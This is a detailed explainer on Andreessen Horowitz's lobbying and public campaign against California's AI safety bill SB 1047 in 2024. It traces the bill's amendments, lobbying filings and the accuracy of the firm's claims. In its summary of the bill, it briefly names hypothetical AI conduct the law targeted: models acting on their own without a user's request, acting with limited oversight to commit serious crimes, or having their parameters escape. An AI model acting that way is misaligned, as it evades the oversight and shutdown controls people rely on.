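# Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024

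## The bill, the firm and the course of events

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California Senate bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February, both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, opposed the bill. It paid for lobbying in Sacramento and argued publicly that the bill would harm startups and developers of open-source models, which anyone may download, run and modify.

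a16z campaigned against the bill, but how much the campaign contributed to the veto is harder to establish. The answer depends partly on what the bill contained at each date. Legislators amended it ten times between March and August, so an objection that applied to the early July version may not apply to the one that reached the governor.

### Which models the bill covered

Most of the bill's duties depended on the term "covered model". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled (final) text that both houses passed, set two tests that a newly trained model had to meet to be covered. Its training had to use more than 10^26 FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer), and that computing power had to cost more than $100 million, as reasonably estimated by the developer from average market prices for cloud computing when training began. A model trained for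 $60 million would therefore have fallen outside the bill even if it was very capable, as would an expensive model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for the June 18 hearing, described the models covered by this definition as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". From 2027 a state agency would have reset the computing threshold every year, but it could not have changed the $100 million figure, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. The committee pointed out that any other change to that figure would need new legislation.

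A model could also become covered through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model to adapt it to a task. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, produced a new covered model and legally became its developer. A model fine-tuned below that threshold was a "covered model derivative", as were unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A startup did not become a developer by making such a derivative. The original developer, however, had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model did not pose an unreasonable risk, and this duty caused much of the dispute over open-source models.

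The risk in question was "critical harm", which the enrolled text confined to four kinds of event:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in conduct that would be a serious enough crime if a person committed it;
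- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm did not count if it came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if other software did the damage and the model had not materially contributed to that software. The fourth item was open-ended, but the first three set a high threshold, and ordinary harms such as defamation, small-scale fraud or biased output fell well below it.

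### What a developer had to do

The duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and write and follow a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm, how the tests accounted for later changes to the model, and under what conditions the developer would shut the model down. A senior member of staff was responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol, redacting it only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

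A developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which opponents called a kill switch. In the enrolled text, this meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every covered model and derivative that the developer controlled. The duty therefore did not extend to copies running on a stranger's computer. The Assembly committee had already read the June draft this way, and in its analysis it assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. The bill's wording was looser until August 19, when legislators added "controlled by a developer" to the clause on covered models themselves.

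Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. It did not require a licence or prior state approval, so the developer judged the risk itself and was accountable for that judgement afterwards.

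Each year from January 1, 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. It also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. An event such as the theft or escape of a model's parameters, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill also protected employees and contractors from retaliation if they took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, even if the danger broke no law or the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

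The Attorney General could sue over violations. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages and issue injunctions.

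The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. A consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, if the legislature funded it.

### The firm and the other parties

A venture capital firm pools investors' money in funds and buys shares in young companies. Most of these companies fail, and the firm profits from the few whose shares later sell for many times the purchase price. It therefore has a direct interest in any law that might raise those companies' costs or lower their value. In a letter to Wiener dated August 2, 2024, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said it had over $35 billion in committed capital and had invested in nearly 100 AI development firms, including open-source developers. It added that several AI startups it had funded had each raised well over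 $100 million to pay for training. The firm offered these figures, which are its own, as proof of its expertise, but they also show how much it had at stake.

In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside organisations that promote it, not the legislator who is its author. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose parent organisation had gathered signatures in 2023 for a statement on the risk of extinction from AI; Economic Security California Action, which was concerned about concentration in the AI market; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* listed the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo among the supporters. It listed Meta, Google, the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li and the startup incubator Y Combinator among the opponents,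 and reported that more than 130 founders had signed Y Combinator's letter of protest. The AI developer Anthropic offered to support the bill if it was amended.

Many others opposed SB 1047, some of them before a16z did. The official list of opponents in the Senate's analysis for the April 2 hearing included nine trade associations, among them the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, but not a16z.

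### From introduction to the August amendments

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Its spring version differed a good deal from the final one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the analysis for an April hearing, described a definition with no $100 million test. A model was covered if it used more than 10^26 FLOP or if one could expect it to perform about as well as models that did. Before training, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a "hazardous capability". If it could not, the bill's full set of precautions applied. The analysis also used the phrase "kill switch", which critics later emphasized, to explain full shutdown.

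The bill moved through the Senate almost unopposed. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which reproduces the legislature's record of actions, shows no votes against it in three Senate committees and a floor vote of 32 to 1 on May 21. By the Assembly hearing in June, the definition of a covered model included the $100 million test. The committee's amendments then removed the determination before training, so all covered models came under the same duties. In the Assembly, votes against the bill began in July. The Judiciary Committee passed it 9 to 1 on July 2, and the Appropriations Committee passed it 11 to 3 on August 15, with amendments printed on August 19.

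Those amendments were the most important made to the bill. The news organisation CalMatters reprints the successive versions on its page *SB 1047* (2024), where readers can compare them clause by clause.

| Provision | July 3 | August 19 | August 22, and enrolled text of September 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly filing on compliance | Certification under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division | Signed statement, to the Attorney General | As on August 19 |
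| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | As on August 19 |
| Body that updates the thresholds | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | Government Operations Agency, with approval of a nine-member board | As on August 19, with rules on board members' independence |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | 3×10^25 FLOP or more | 3×10^25 FLOP or more, and over $10 million | As on August 19 |
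| Start of yearly outside audits | 2028 | 2026 | As on August 19 |

The July text of SB 1047 required a chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, so that person could be prosecuted for a wilfully false certificate. The August text kept the signature and most of the contents but called the document a "statement of compliance" and removed the reference to perjury. The a16z letter had attacked the perjury clause seventeen days earlier. The Y Combinator letter had also attacked it, warning that developers might go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Because both letters came before the change, their timing cannot be used to separate their influence.

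The Frontier Model Division would have been a new state office that reviewed certifications, issued guidance and charged fees to cover its costs. The August amendments removed it from the bill but kept some of its functions, sending developers' filings to the Attorney General and giving the power to make regulations to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department. This change has a likely source other than a16z, since The Markup reported before the amendments that Anthropic had asked for the division's removal and that Wiener had told an audience at Y Combinator he was open to it.

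The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" altered what a developer had to show. The July text required a developer's protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Although the text said this did not mean full or practical certainty, the standard still emphasized the result. "Reasonable care" emphasizes conduct and is close to California's ordinary negligence rule, under which people are liable for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The August text listed factors for a court to weigh, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

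The July text set a computing threshold for fine-tuning but no cost threshold, and the August amendments added one of $10 million. The drafters also put that figure into the definition of a derivative. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned derivatives now covered only copies whose fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Copies fine-tuned for less were neither covered models nor derivatives unless another clause covered them. It is hard to believe that anyone intended this, since cheap fine-tuning is an obvious way to strip a model of its safeguards, but the wording stayed in the enrolled text.

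Some of the August changes were stricter on developers. They moved audits forward by two years and required developers to publish the redacted protocol. Another change favoured developers by limiting penalties to violations that caused actual harm or an imminent threat, whereas the July text had allowed penalties for any violation from 2026 onward. The August 22 amendments were minor by comparison and dealt with the membership of the board that would approve the agency's regulations.

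### The final votes and the veto

The amended bill passed both houses by wide margins. The Assembly approved it on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate concurred on August 29 by 30 to 9. Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) gave lower counts on the day, 41 to 7 and 29 to 9, but the legislature's record has the larger figures. Senate opposition had grown from one vote to nine in three months, even though the bill had become milder in several respects. A summer of organised lobbying may well explain part of that growth, but the tallies cannot show whose lobbying was responsible.

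The bill went to Newsom on September 9. He vetoed it on September 29, giving his reasons in a written message, and the bill returned to the Senate. The record lists no Senate vote to override the veto.

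## What the state lobbying filings show

California requires organisations that pay for lobbying to report it to the state. The filings confirm that a16z lobbied on SB 1047 between July and September 2024. The firm's spending on state lobbying is unconfirmed for every quarter of that year, and even a confirmed total wouldn't show how much it spent on SB 1047, because the total would cover all the bills it lobbied on.

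### How disclosure works

California's Political Reform Act of 1974 makes both sides of a lobbying contract report every quarter. An organisation that pays its own lobbyists or a lobbying firm to influence state decisions (a "lobbyist employer") files Form 635. A lobbying firm files Form 625, with an entry for each client. The Secretary of State publishes both forms in the Cal-Access database, and the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) enforces the rules.

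The employer reports on Form 635 what it paid each lobbying firm, what it paid its own lobbyists, and its other payments to influence state decisions. It also lists the bills it lobbied on and the agencies it approached. The lobbying firm reports on Form 625 the fees and reimbursed expenses it received from each client and the bills it worked on for that client. Readers can therefore check one report against the other. For example, California Target Book's *AB 39*, a page of filings that mention that bill, shows that the California Low-Income Consumer Coalition reported paying the lobbying firm Corbin and Kaiser $9,000 in the last quarter of 2023, and that the firm reported receiving the same amount from the coalition.

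Neither form requires filers to report an amount per bill. An employer that spent $30,000 in a quarter and lobbied on six bills reports the total and the six bill numbers. Any one of those bills may have accounted for nearly all of the spending or almost none of it. Filers also don't have to say whether they support or oppose a bill. The California Land Title Association chose to state that it opposed SB 1047, but most filers, including a16z, gave only the bill number.

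A lobbying report may list a bill that the firm did not work on that quarter. Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm working for Amazon, reported that it had lobbied the governor's office and the legislature on SB 1047 in July to September 2024. Its report for October to December, as reproduced in California Target Book's *AB 1008*, repeats that description word for word, although Newsom had vetoed the bill before that quarter began. Ballard most likely copied the wording from its earlier report.

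Each lobbying report is due at the end of the month after the quarter closes. The July to September report covered the August amendments, the final votes and the weeks in which Newsom was deciding, but it was not due until October 31, a month after the veto. While he was deciding, the public could not tell from the filings what anyone had spent on lobbying since June. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) gave the first totals on November 1.

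### What a16z reported

a16z files as AH Capital Management, L.L.C., and it was lobbying in Sacramento before SB 1047 existed. For July to September 2023 it reported work on one bill, AB 39, which set up state oversight of cryptocurrency businesses. Newsom signed AB 39 that October.

For July to September 2024, the firm listed AB 39 again, SB 1047, and AB 2426, which concerned the advertising of digital goods. AB 39 had been law for almost a year, so the firm was presumably lobbying on how the state would implement it. The Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry group, said its own lobbying on AB 39 that quarter was about implementation. The firm's total for the quarter therefore covers SB 1047 and two other bills, at least one of which concerned a subject in which the firm had a large interest.

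The rest is thinner than one would like:

| a16z's report for | Bills listed | Governor's office or agencies listed | Lobbying firm and amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| April–June 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| July–September 2024 | AB 39, AB 2426, SB 1047 | None | Unconfirmed |
| October–December 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

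a16z may have lobbied on SB 1047 in the first half of the year despite the gaps for that period. California Target Book sorts filings by the bills they mention, so an a16z report that listed SB 1047 without AB 39 would not appear beside the other two. The firm was certainly campaigning in public by June 19, when its partner Anjney Midha explained the bill in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024).

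a16z's July to September report does not mention the governor's office, but this does not show that the firm lobbied only the legislature. The Political Reform Act defines "legislative action" to include the governor's decision to sign or veto a bill, so a filer who writes just "SB 1047" has arguably covered both. IBM's own report for the same quarter listed SB 1047 without mentioning the governor's office, but the lobbying firm it paid, Kahn, Soares & Conway, reported lobbying the "Office of the Governor" on the bill, according to the filings in California Target Book's *SB 892*. The Form 625 of whichever lobbying firm a16z paid would likewise be better evidence of whether a16z lobbied the governor's office.

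### Jason Kinney and Axiom Advisors

That firm was, by most accounts, Axiom Advisors, run by Jason Kinney, a longtime adviser and friend of Newsom. Critics mention this hiring more often than any other detail of a16z's Sacramento lobbying, but the public evidence for it is surprisingly slight. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion article published after the veto, stated that a16z had "hired Newsom confidant Jason Kinney as a lobbyist". Before the veto, Lovely had written in *Lies and deception* that the firm had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, without naming the adviser. Both articles attack a16z's campaign, and neither gives a source for the hiring. But the claim is unlikely to have been invented, because it is specific and easy to check against state records.

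Neither article says when a16z hired Kinney. Lovely discusses OpenAI's August 21 letter against the bill, so a16z had hired him by late August or September at the latest. If a16z hired him in August, as the bill neared the governor's desk, the purpose was most likely to reach Newsom about SB 1047. If the contract went back to 2023, it may have begun with cryptocurrency, and SB 1047 was added later. Form 602, the authorisation that a new client signs and the lobbying firm files with the state, would show when the work began.

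Whether Kinney was a registered lobbyist is also unconfirmed. Journalists use "lobbyist" loosely, but California law defines the term. An outside lobbyist must register after earning $2,000 or more in a month for communicating directly with officials to influence their decisions. A consultant who tells a client whom to approach and what to stress, but leaves the conversations to colleagues, can stay unregistered.

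Axiom itself was registered and appears in FPPC's *Lobbying Firms 2023 2024 List* (2023), so its lobbyists could work for a16z whatever Kinney's own status was. CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Axiom Advisors* lists the firm's testimony before legislative committees. The ten most recent appearances, from July 2023 to May 2026, were all by staff other than Kinney, and none concerned SB 1047. These records provide little evidence about Kinney's role, because a lobbyist valued for knowing the governor has no particular reason to testify before a committee, and a governor holds no hearing before a veto.

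Axiom's later filings give a rough idea of its fees. In the first quarter of 2025 it reported $25,000 from Rewiring America, a group that promotes electric appliances, and $60,000 from the California Building Industry Association. A contract with a16z may have cost something similar, but that is only a guess at the order of magnitude. Evidence on whether Kinney's friendship with Newsom affected the decision should be sought in the record of the veto.

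### What other companies paid

Payments by other opponents and interested companies give some idea of what lobbying on SB 1047 cost. The fairest comparison uses a single quarter and only the fees and expenses paid to outside lobbying firms. The table draws on filings that California Target Book collects for SB 892 and AB 1008, two other technology bills from the same session. Every contract in the table listed SB 1047.

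| Client, July–September 2024 | Lobbying firm | Amount | Bills listed | Governor's office listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pinnacle Advocacy | $34,500 | 6 | No |
| Amazon | Ballard Partners | $60,000 | 6 | Yes |
| Amazon | California Advisors | $60,429 | 20 | No |
| Amazon | Boot Advocacy | $37,500 | 12 | No |
| IBM | Kahn, Soares & Conway | $28,000 | 3 | Yes |
| California Chamber of Commerce | California Advisors | $15,000 | 5 | No |

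Amazon paid at least four firms that listed SB 1047, and the four contracts totaled $192,429. Its contract with one of them, Pinnacle, was for $34,500, about as much as IBM spent. Pinnacle's fee was the same in the previous quarter, which suggests a standing retainer more than a response to any one bill.

IBM's figures are the most suggestive. It paid Kahn, Soares & Conway $14,000 in April to June for work on four bills and on AI legislation generally with the governor's office. The next quarter it paid $28,000 for work on three bills, and SB 1047 was the only one on which the firm reported lobbying the governor. The extra $14,000 was plausibly related to SB 1047, but it is a tiny amount for a company of IBM's size.

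The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* put Meta and Google's combined lobbying spending at nearly $800,000 for January to June 2024, on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. Because that figure covers all the reported lobbying by two companies over two quarters, it isn't comparable to a single contract in the table. It does include one comparable payment, the $48,000 Meta paid in the first quarter to Fernandez Jensen Kimmelshue Government Affairs, which listed more than twenty bills as well as the governor's office.

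Google then reported spending $10.7 million from July to September, its highest quarterly figure in California, according to Bloomberg Government. That was more than thirteen times what Google and Meta together had spent in the previous six months. Google was also fighting AB 886, a bill to make technology platforms pay news outlets. LAist reported that Google's disclosure for the quarter covered more than 30 bills without breaking down the spending, so it does not show how much went toward opposing SB 1047. Senator Wiener, who introduced SB 1047, told LAist that Google's lobbying seemed to focus on the journalism bill. "It was not a tidal wave of activity," he said of the company's work against his own bill in the Capitol.

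The lobbying spending of the bill's three sponsors remains unconfirmed, so the filings do not establish that opponents outspent them by any particular margin. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reported, citing a Senate analysis, that more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, though this count gives a small company that signed a form letter the same weight as Google.

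CalMatters (2024) added up the reports of every lobbyist employer in the state and found nearly $168 million in spending for July to September 2024, a record for one quarter and up from $131 million the quarter before. Amazon's four contracts made up little more than 0.1% of the July to September total. a16z spent about $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024. That figure gives an idea of the firm's means, but it doesn't include lobbying in Sacramento, since federal reports cover lobbying in Washington.

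### What the filings miss and what they blur

Wiener also told LAist that Google had seemed to direct its efforts against SB 1047 outside the Capitol. That is arguably even more true of a16z, because so much of its campaign was public. California's lobbying rules cover contact with officials, including efforts to get other people to contact them. If a company pays for an advertisement or web page that urges people to write to their legislators or the governor, it must report the payment as lobbying on Form 635. This requirement doesn't extend to essays or podcasts that only argue against a bill, even if legislators read or hear them.

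a16z's material fell on both sides of this line. Lovely noted that the firm urged voters to lobby against the bill, so some of the cost of its letters and website may have been reportable. Any such spending would go into the form's category of other payments, as part of a sum covering all the filer's bills. It would not tell a reader how much a16z spent on publicity against SB 1047.

The partners' own time is worth more than any of the retainers in the table, but it is mostly undisclosed. Fortune (2024) described a16z partner Martin Casado as "a particularly forceful voice" among the venture capitalists who opposed the bill. A partner's interviews and social media posts are ordinary political speech, and the state does not require the firm to report their value.

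Founders are another channel of influence. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed the bill, told Pluribus News that venture capital had been able to activate a network of AI companies against it. Klein was an opponent in this fight and offered no documents, but such influence is plausible for a firm with nearly 100 AI investments. A founder who hears from an investor that a bill would hurt the company may well write to Sacramento, and a founder who writes without being paid to is not a lobbyist. The filings don't show whether the founder would have written anyway.

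Trade associations also make it harder to trace who paid for lobbying, because they report it as their own. On August 6, four days after a16z wrote to Wiener, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. In its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), NVCA spoke for the country's venture investors in general and warned that the bill could "stifle innovation". No filing shows how much of the letter's cost each member covered through dues. The California Chamber of Commerce's $15,000 contract is similarly hard to attribute, because it was reported as the Chamber's spending although the money came from its members.

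Subcontracting can hide a client's name. In 2023 the lobbying firm Majority Advisors reported payments from another lobbying firm, California Strategies & Advocacy, for work on AB 39, and the entry did not name the client. A search of Cal-Access for "AH Capital Management" would not find an arrangement like that.

Other entries make an investment firm look more active in politics than it is. Under a 2010 law, people paid to seek investments from California's big public pension funds generally have to register as lobbyists, even if they never discuss a bill. This is why FPPC's *Lobbyist Employers 2023 2024 List* (2023) includes asset managers such as Anchorage Capital Group and Angelo Gordon, and why the California Secretary of State's *Lobbying Directory 2023 2024* includes lobbyists for Cerberus Capital Management in New York and AXA Investment Managers in Greenwich, Connecticut. Venture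 capital firms also raise money from pension funds, so the presence of a16z on a list of lobbyist employers, or of its staff in a directory of lobbyists, would not by itself show that it had lobbied on legislation. Its July to September 2024 report is better evidence because it lists SB 1047 by number and doesn't list any pension funds.

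## What the firm told the public, checked against the bill

The lobbying reports leave out most of a16z's public campaign, but the firm's letters and interviews are on record, and readers can compare them with the bill. The comparison has to use the version that was current when a16z made each statement, because some objections applied to one draft but not the next.

### The exchange between a16z and Wiener

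On June 6, Midha and Harris (2024), in *California's Senate Bill 1047*, introduced a podcast conversation about the bill and asked listeners to "spread the word". On June 19, the firm published an edited version as a question-and-answer interview with Midha, which ended with advice to call Assembly members and post on Twitter. The June 5 version of the bill was current on both dates.

By July 1, Y Combinator had also sent a letter opposing the bill. That day, Wiener (2024) replied to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He objected to their letters, podcasts and social media posts, and to a website he did not name. He said neither organisation had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. The June 20 version of the bill was in print at the time.

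a16z replied on August 2, when the July 3 version was in print. Its 14-page letter, signed by chief legal officer Jaikumar Ramaswamy, went through Wiener's points one by one but offered no alternative wording. A disclaimer on a16z's website attributes interviews to the individuals who give them and not to the firm. Ramaswamy nevertheless defended a statement from the June interview as one "a16z has expressed publicly", so it is fair to treat the interview as part of the firm's case.

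### Whether the bill covered startups

Ramaswamy was right that the bill contained no exemption for startups. Under the July 3 text, any company that trained a covered model became a developer, regardless of its age or size. Wiener's assurance that the bill did not apply to startups rested on a reasonable forecast that they would not spend more than $100 million on training. In a July 19 analysis, the law firm Orrick (2024) described the duties as falling on those who train "the most powerful and well-funded" models.

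Andreessen Horowitz answered that training costs "routinely exceed" $100 million even for early-stage startups. Its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold counted only the cost of the computing power used to train one model, whereas investors' money also pays for staff, data, failed experiments and serving customers. To reach the threshold, a startup that had raised $150 million would have had to spend two-thirds of it on computing power for a single model. Some of the richest startups might have done so, but the letter did not name one that had.

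The letter also counted at least three existing models above the bill's threshold, up from none 16 months earlier, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year. But the threshold it used, 3×10^25 FLOP, applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Its examples were Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, by estimate, GPT-4. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these models from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 FLOP. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached it. The letter had better reason to expect more models to qualify as training budgets grew, though each would still have needed a budget above $100 million.

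Both a16z statements compared the bill to outdated technology rules. Ramaswamy cited export controls from the 1990s that would have covered today's smartphones. In the June interview, a16z's interviewer told Midha that a 1990s Macintosh would have counted as a national security threat by "this bill's parameters", and Midha called this a great example. The Macintosh claim is false because the export controls measured how fast a machine ran, while SB 1047 measured the total computation used to train a model. An iPhone 14, at the speed given in Ramaswamy's letter, would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. The $100 million test also addressed the problem a16z described, since cheaper computing would have taken models out of the bill's scope.

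Midha was also wrong about how better algorithms would affect the bill's coverage. He argued that they would let models trained with far less computing power match the largest models of the time, and that the threshold would "quickly expand" to cover them. That was a fair criticism of the spring version, which covered models with similar performance, but the June 5 amendments had already deleted that test. Under the amended bill, models that needed less computing power were more likely to fall below the threshold.

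Y Combinator's letter, as Wiener quoted it, suggested that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm. Ramaswamy also warned that the bill's broad definition of artificial intelligence might cover ordinary tools. But the definition imposed no duties by itself, and the computing and cost thresholds excluded ordinary software.

### Fine-tuning and a $5 million example

The letter's argument about fine-tuning was better. Wiener had written that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train. Ramaswamy replied that it also covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". He was right that the July 3 text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. But it did set a minimum amount of computing power, which he quoted a few lines later, and that much computing power was expensive.

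Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic in his commentary *SB 1047 Is Weakened*: 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. At those prices, reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP would have cost roughly $21 million to $33 million.

If a startup downloads a covered model and spends $5 million on computing power to fine-tune it, the money buys between 4.5×10^24 and 7.1×10^24 FLOP at Clark's prices, less than a quarter of the threshold.

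| | July 3 text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Is the startup a developer? | No, it used less than 3×10^25 FLOP | No, it also spent less than $10 million |
| Status of the fine-tuned copy | Covered model derivative | Not a covered model; the drafting error leaves its status as a derivative unclear |
| The startup's duties as a developer | None | None |
| The same $5 million if computing power became ten times cheaper | All of a developer's duties, if the threshold stayed the same | None |

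The last row shows the flaw in the July text. If prices fell far enough, the startup would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, report incidents and certify its compliance under penalty of perjury. The Frontier Model Division could also have lowered the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027, so Ramaswamy's complaint about its discretion was partly justified here.

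The August amendments dealt with this objection. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* said that no agency could change the new $10 million minimum, and that fine-tuning by earlier users would not count towards a later user's total. The second point matters for open-source models that several users have fine-tuned in turn.

Ramaswamy went further and wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. This was wrong under the July text, which defined even lightly modified copies as derivatives, with no minimum computing power or cost, but making one created no legal duties. The bill might still have affected the startup indirectly, for example if the original developer had restricted access to its model. A court could also have ordered a developer to shut down a dangerous model that other companies used through its servers, but that order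 would not have reached the startup's downloaded copy.

### What developers had to prove and sign

In the June interview, Midha said that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous capabilities the bill listed, which he called "an impossible standard to meet". Such proof would have been impossible, but the bill's June 5 text required only "reasonable assurance", which it said did not mean full or practical certainty. The interview's introduction also said that developers would need to certify their models as free of hazardous capabilities before training. This certification was optional, and a developer who made it avoided the bill's heavier precautions.

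The claim about criminal liability had more basis, because the June and July texts required certifications under penalty of perjury. The interview's introduction was roughly right that misrepresenting a model's capabilities could lead to jail. But Midha spoke of criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad", and Y Combinator wrote that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Both were false. Wiener pointed out that perjury requires a knowingly false statement and that a mistaken prediction is not a crime. The June 5 text also protected a developer who wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith, if the developer reported the error in time and stopped operating the model until it complied.

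Andreessen Horowitz conceded in August that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury. Ramaswamy argued instead that the certificate required judgements no officer could make with confidence, such as how much harm a model might reasonably cause, and that an officer might be prosecuted for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". The risk of prosecution does not follow from his own account of the law, under which the officer must know the relevant facts. An officer who honestly thinks a risk is too remote to mention is not lying by leaving it out. Ramaswamy also argued that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. This is plausible, and companies' financial disclosures have the same problem. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, which ended the threat of prosecution.

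Wiener was less accurate than Ramaswamy on civil liability. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed, but neither the June 20 nor the July 3 text made fines depend on harm. Ramaswamy was therefore right that the bill created new civil liability for covered developers, although he understated their existing liability. He relied on a rule that limits negligence claims for purely economic loss when a contract exists. Victims of a biological weapon would have suffered physical injury and would usually have had no contract with the developer. The August amendments tied fines to harm or imminent threat, which brought the bill closer to Wiener's description. The enrolled text also exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public records requests, which addressed another of Ramaswamy's complaints.

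### Shutdown and open-source release

a16z made two arguments about open-source models, and they deserve different verdicts. The weaker one concerned the shutdown duty. Y Combinator had warned that this duty and the safety tests could amount to a "de facto ban" on open-source development, and Wiener replied that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that shutdown did not apply to models outside a developer's possession.

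The June 5 text had the clearest wording. It limited shutdown to machines controlled by the developer or by a computing cluster's operator, and it exempted models released under a licence open to anyone. The policy tracker MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described the exemption as a response to open-source developers' worries. The June 20 amendments removed this exemption. Their new definition of full shutdown listed the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer".

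Andreessen Horowitz pointed to the words missing from the middle item. Ramaswamy concluded that developers had to be able to shut down every covered model, even those they did not control. Read alone, the item supports that conclusion. But the July 3 text also classed any unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative. A copy on a stranger's computer was therefore a derivative outside the developer's control, so the shutdown duty did not cover it. This is the better reading, but the drafting was loose enough that a cautious lawyer would have wanted it fixed, and calling it "crystal clear" was too generous. The August amendments added the missing words.

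Ramaswamy's other objections to the shutdown duty were weaker. He argued that developers would have to build a kill switch into every model because they could not know before training whether it would be covered. But companies plan training runs large enough to be covered in advance, and the bill let developers estimate the training cost themselves. He also compared kill switches to backdoors that hackers might exploit. The bill required developers to be able to stop a model, which they can do by turning off their own servers, and did not require any code inside the model.

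The firm's stronger argument was about what other people might do with a released model. Midha exaggerated in comparing the bill to holding carmakers liable for "every accident" caused by drivers who had modified their cars, since the bill dealt only with catastrophic harms and unreasonable risks. But the July text did forbid a developer to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative could cause catastrophic harm, and other people could make derivatives by fine-tuning. Mowshowitz, who wanted the bill to pass, acknowledged that users can easily remove safeguards from open models. The developer of a model that could help cause mass casualties once its safeguards were removed might therefore have had no lawful way to release it openly.

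This would have restricted the open release of some very large models but not ended open-source AI, most of which fell below the thresholds. Midha's prediction that the bill would leave open-source research "completely crushed" was therefore far too strong, but so was Wiener's claim that it "does nothing to stifle" open-source development. Wiener pointed to an advisory committee and a board seat for the open-source community, and Ramaswamy fairly replied that neither exempted anyone from any requirement. The August amendments kept the duty over derivatives but softened it to reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer's own conduct had not caused or materially enabled. Whether developers of the most powerful models should answer for foreseeable modifications is a policy disagreement that the bill's text cannot settle.

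### Whether developers would leave California

Midha predicted that "most startups" would have to move to friendlier states or countries. The bill would have covered few startups, if any, so at most the prediction could apply to large developers. Wiener answered that moving would not help them, because the bill applied to all developers doing business in California, wherever they were based.

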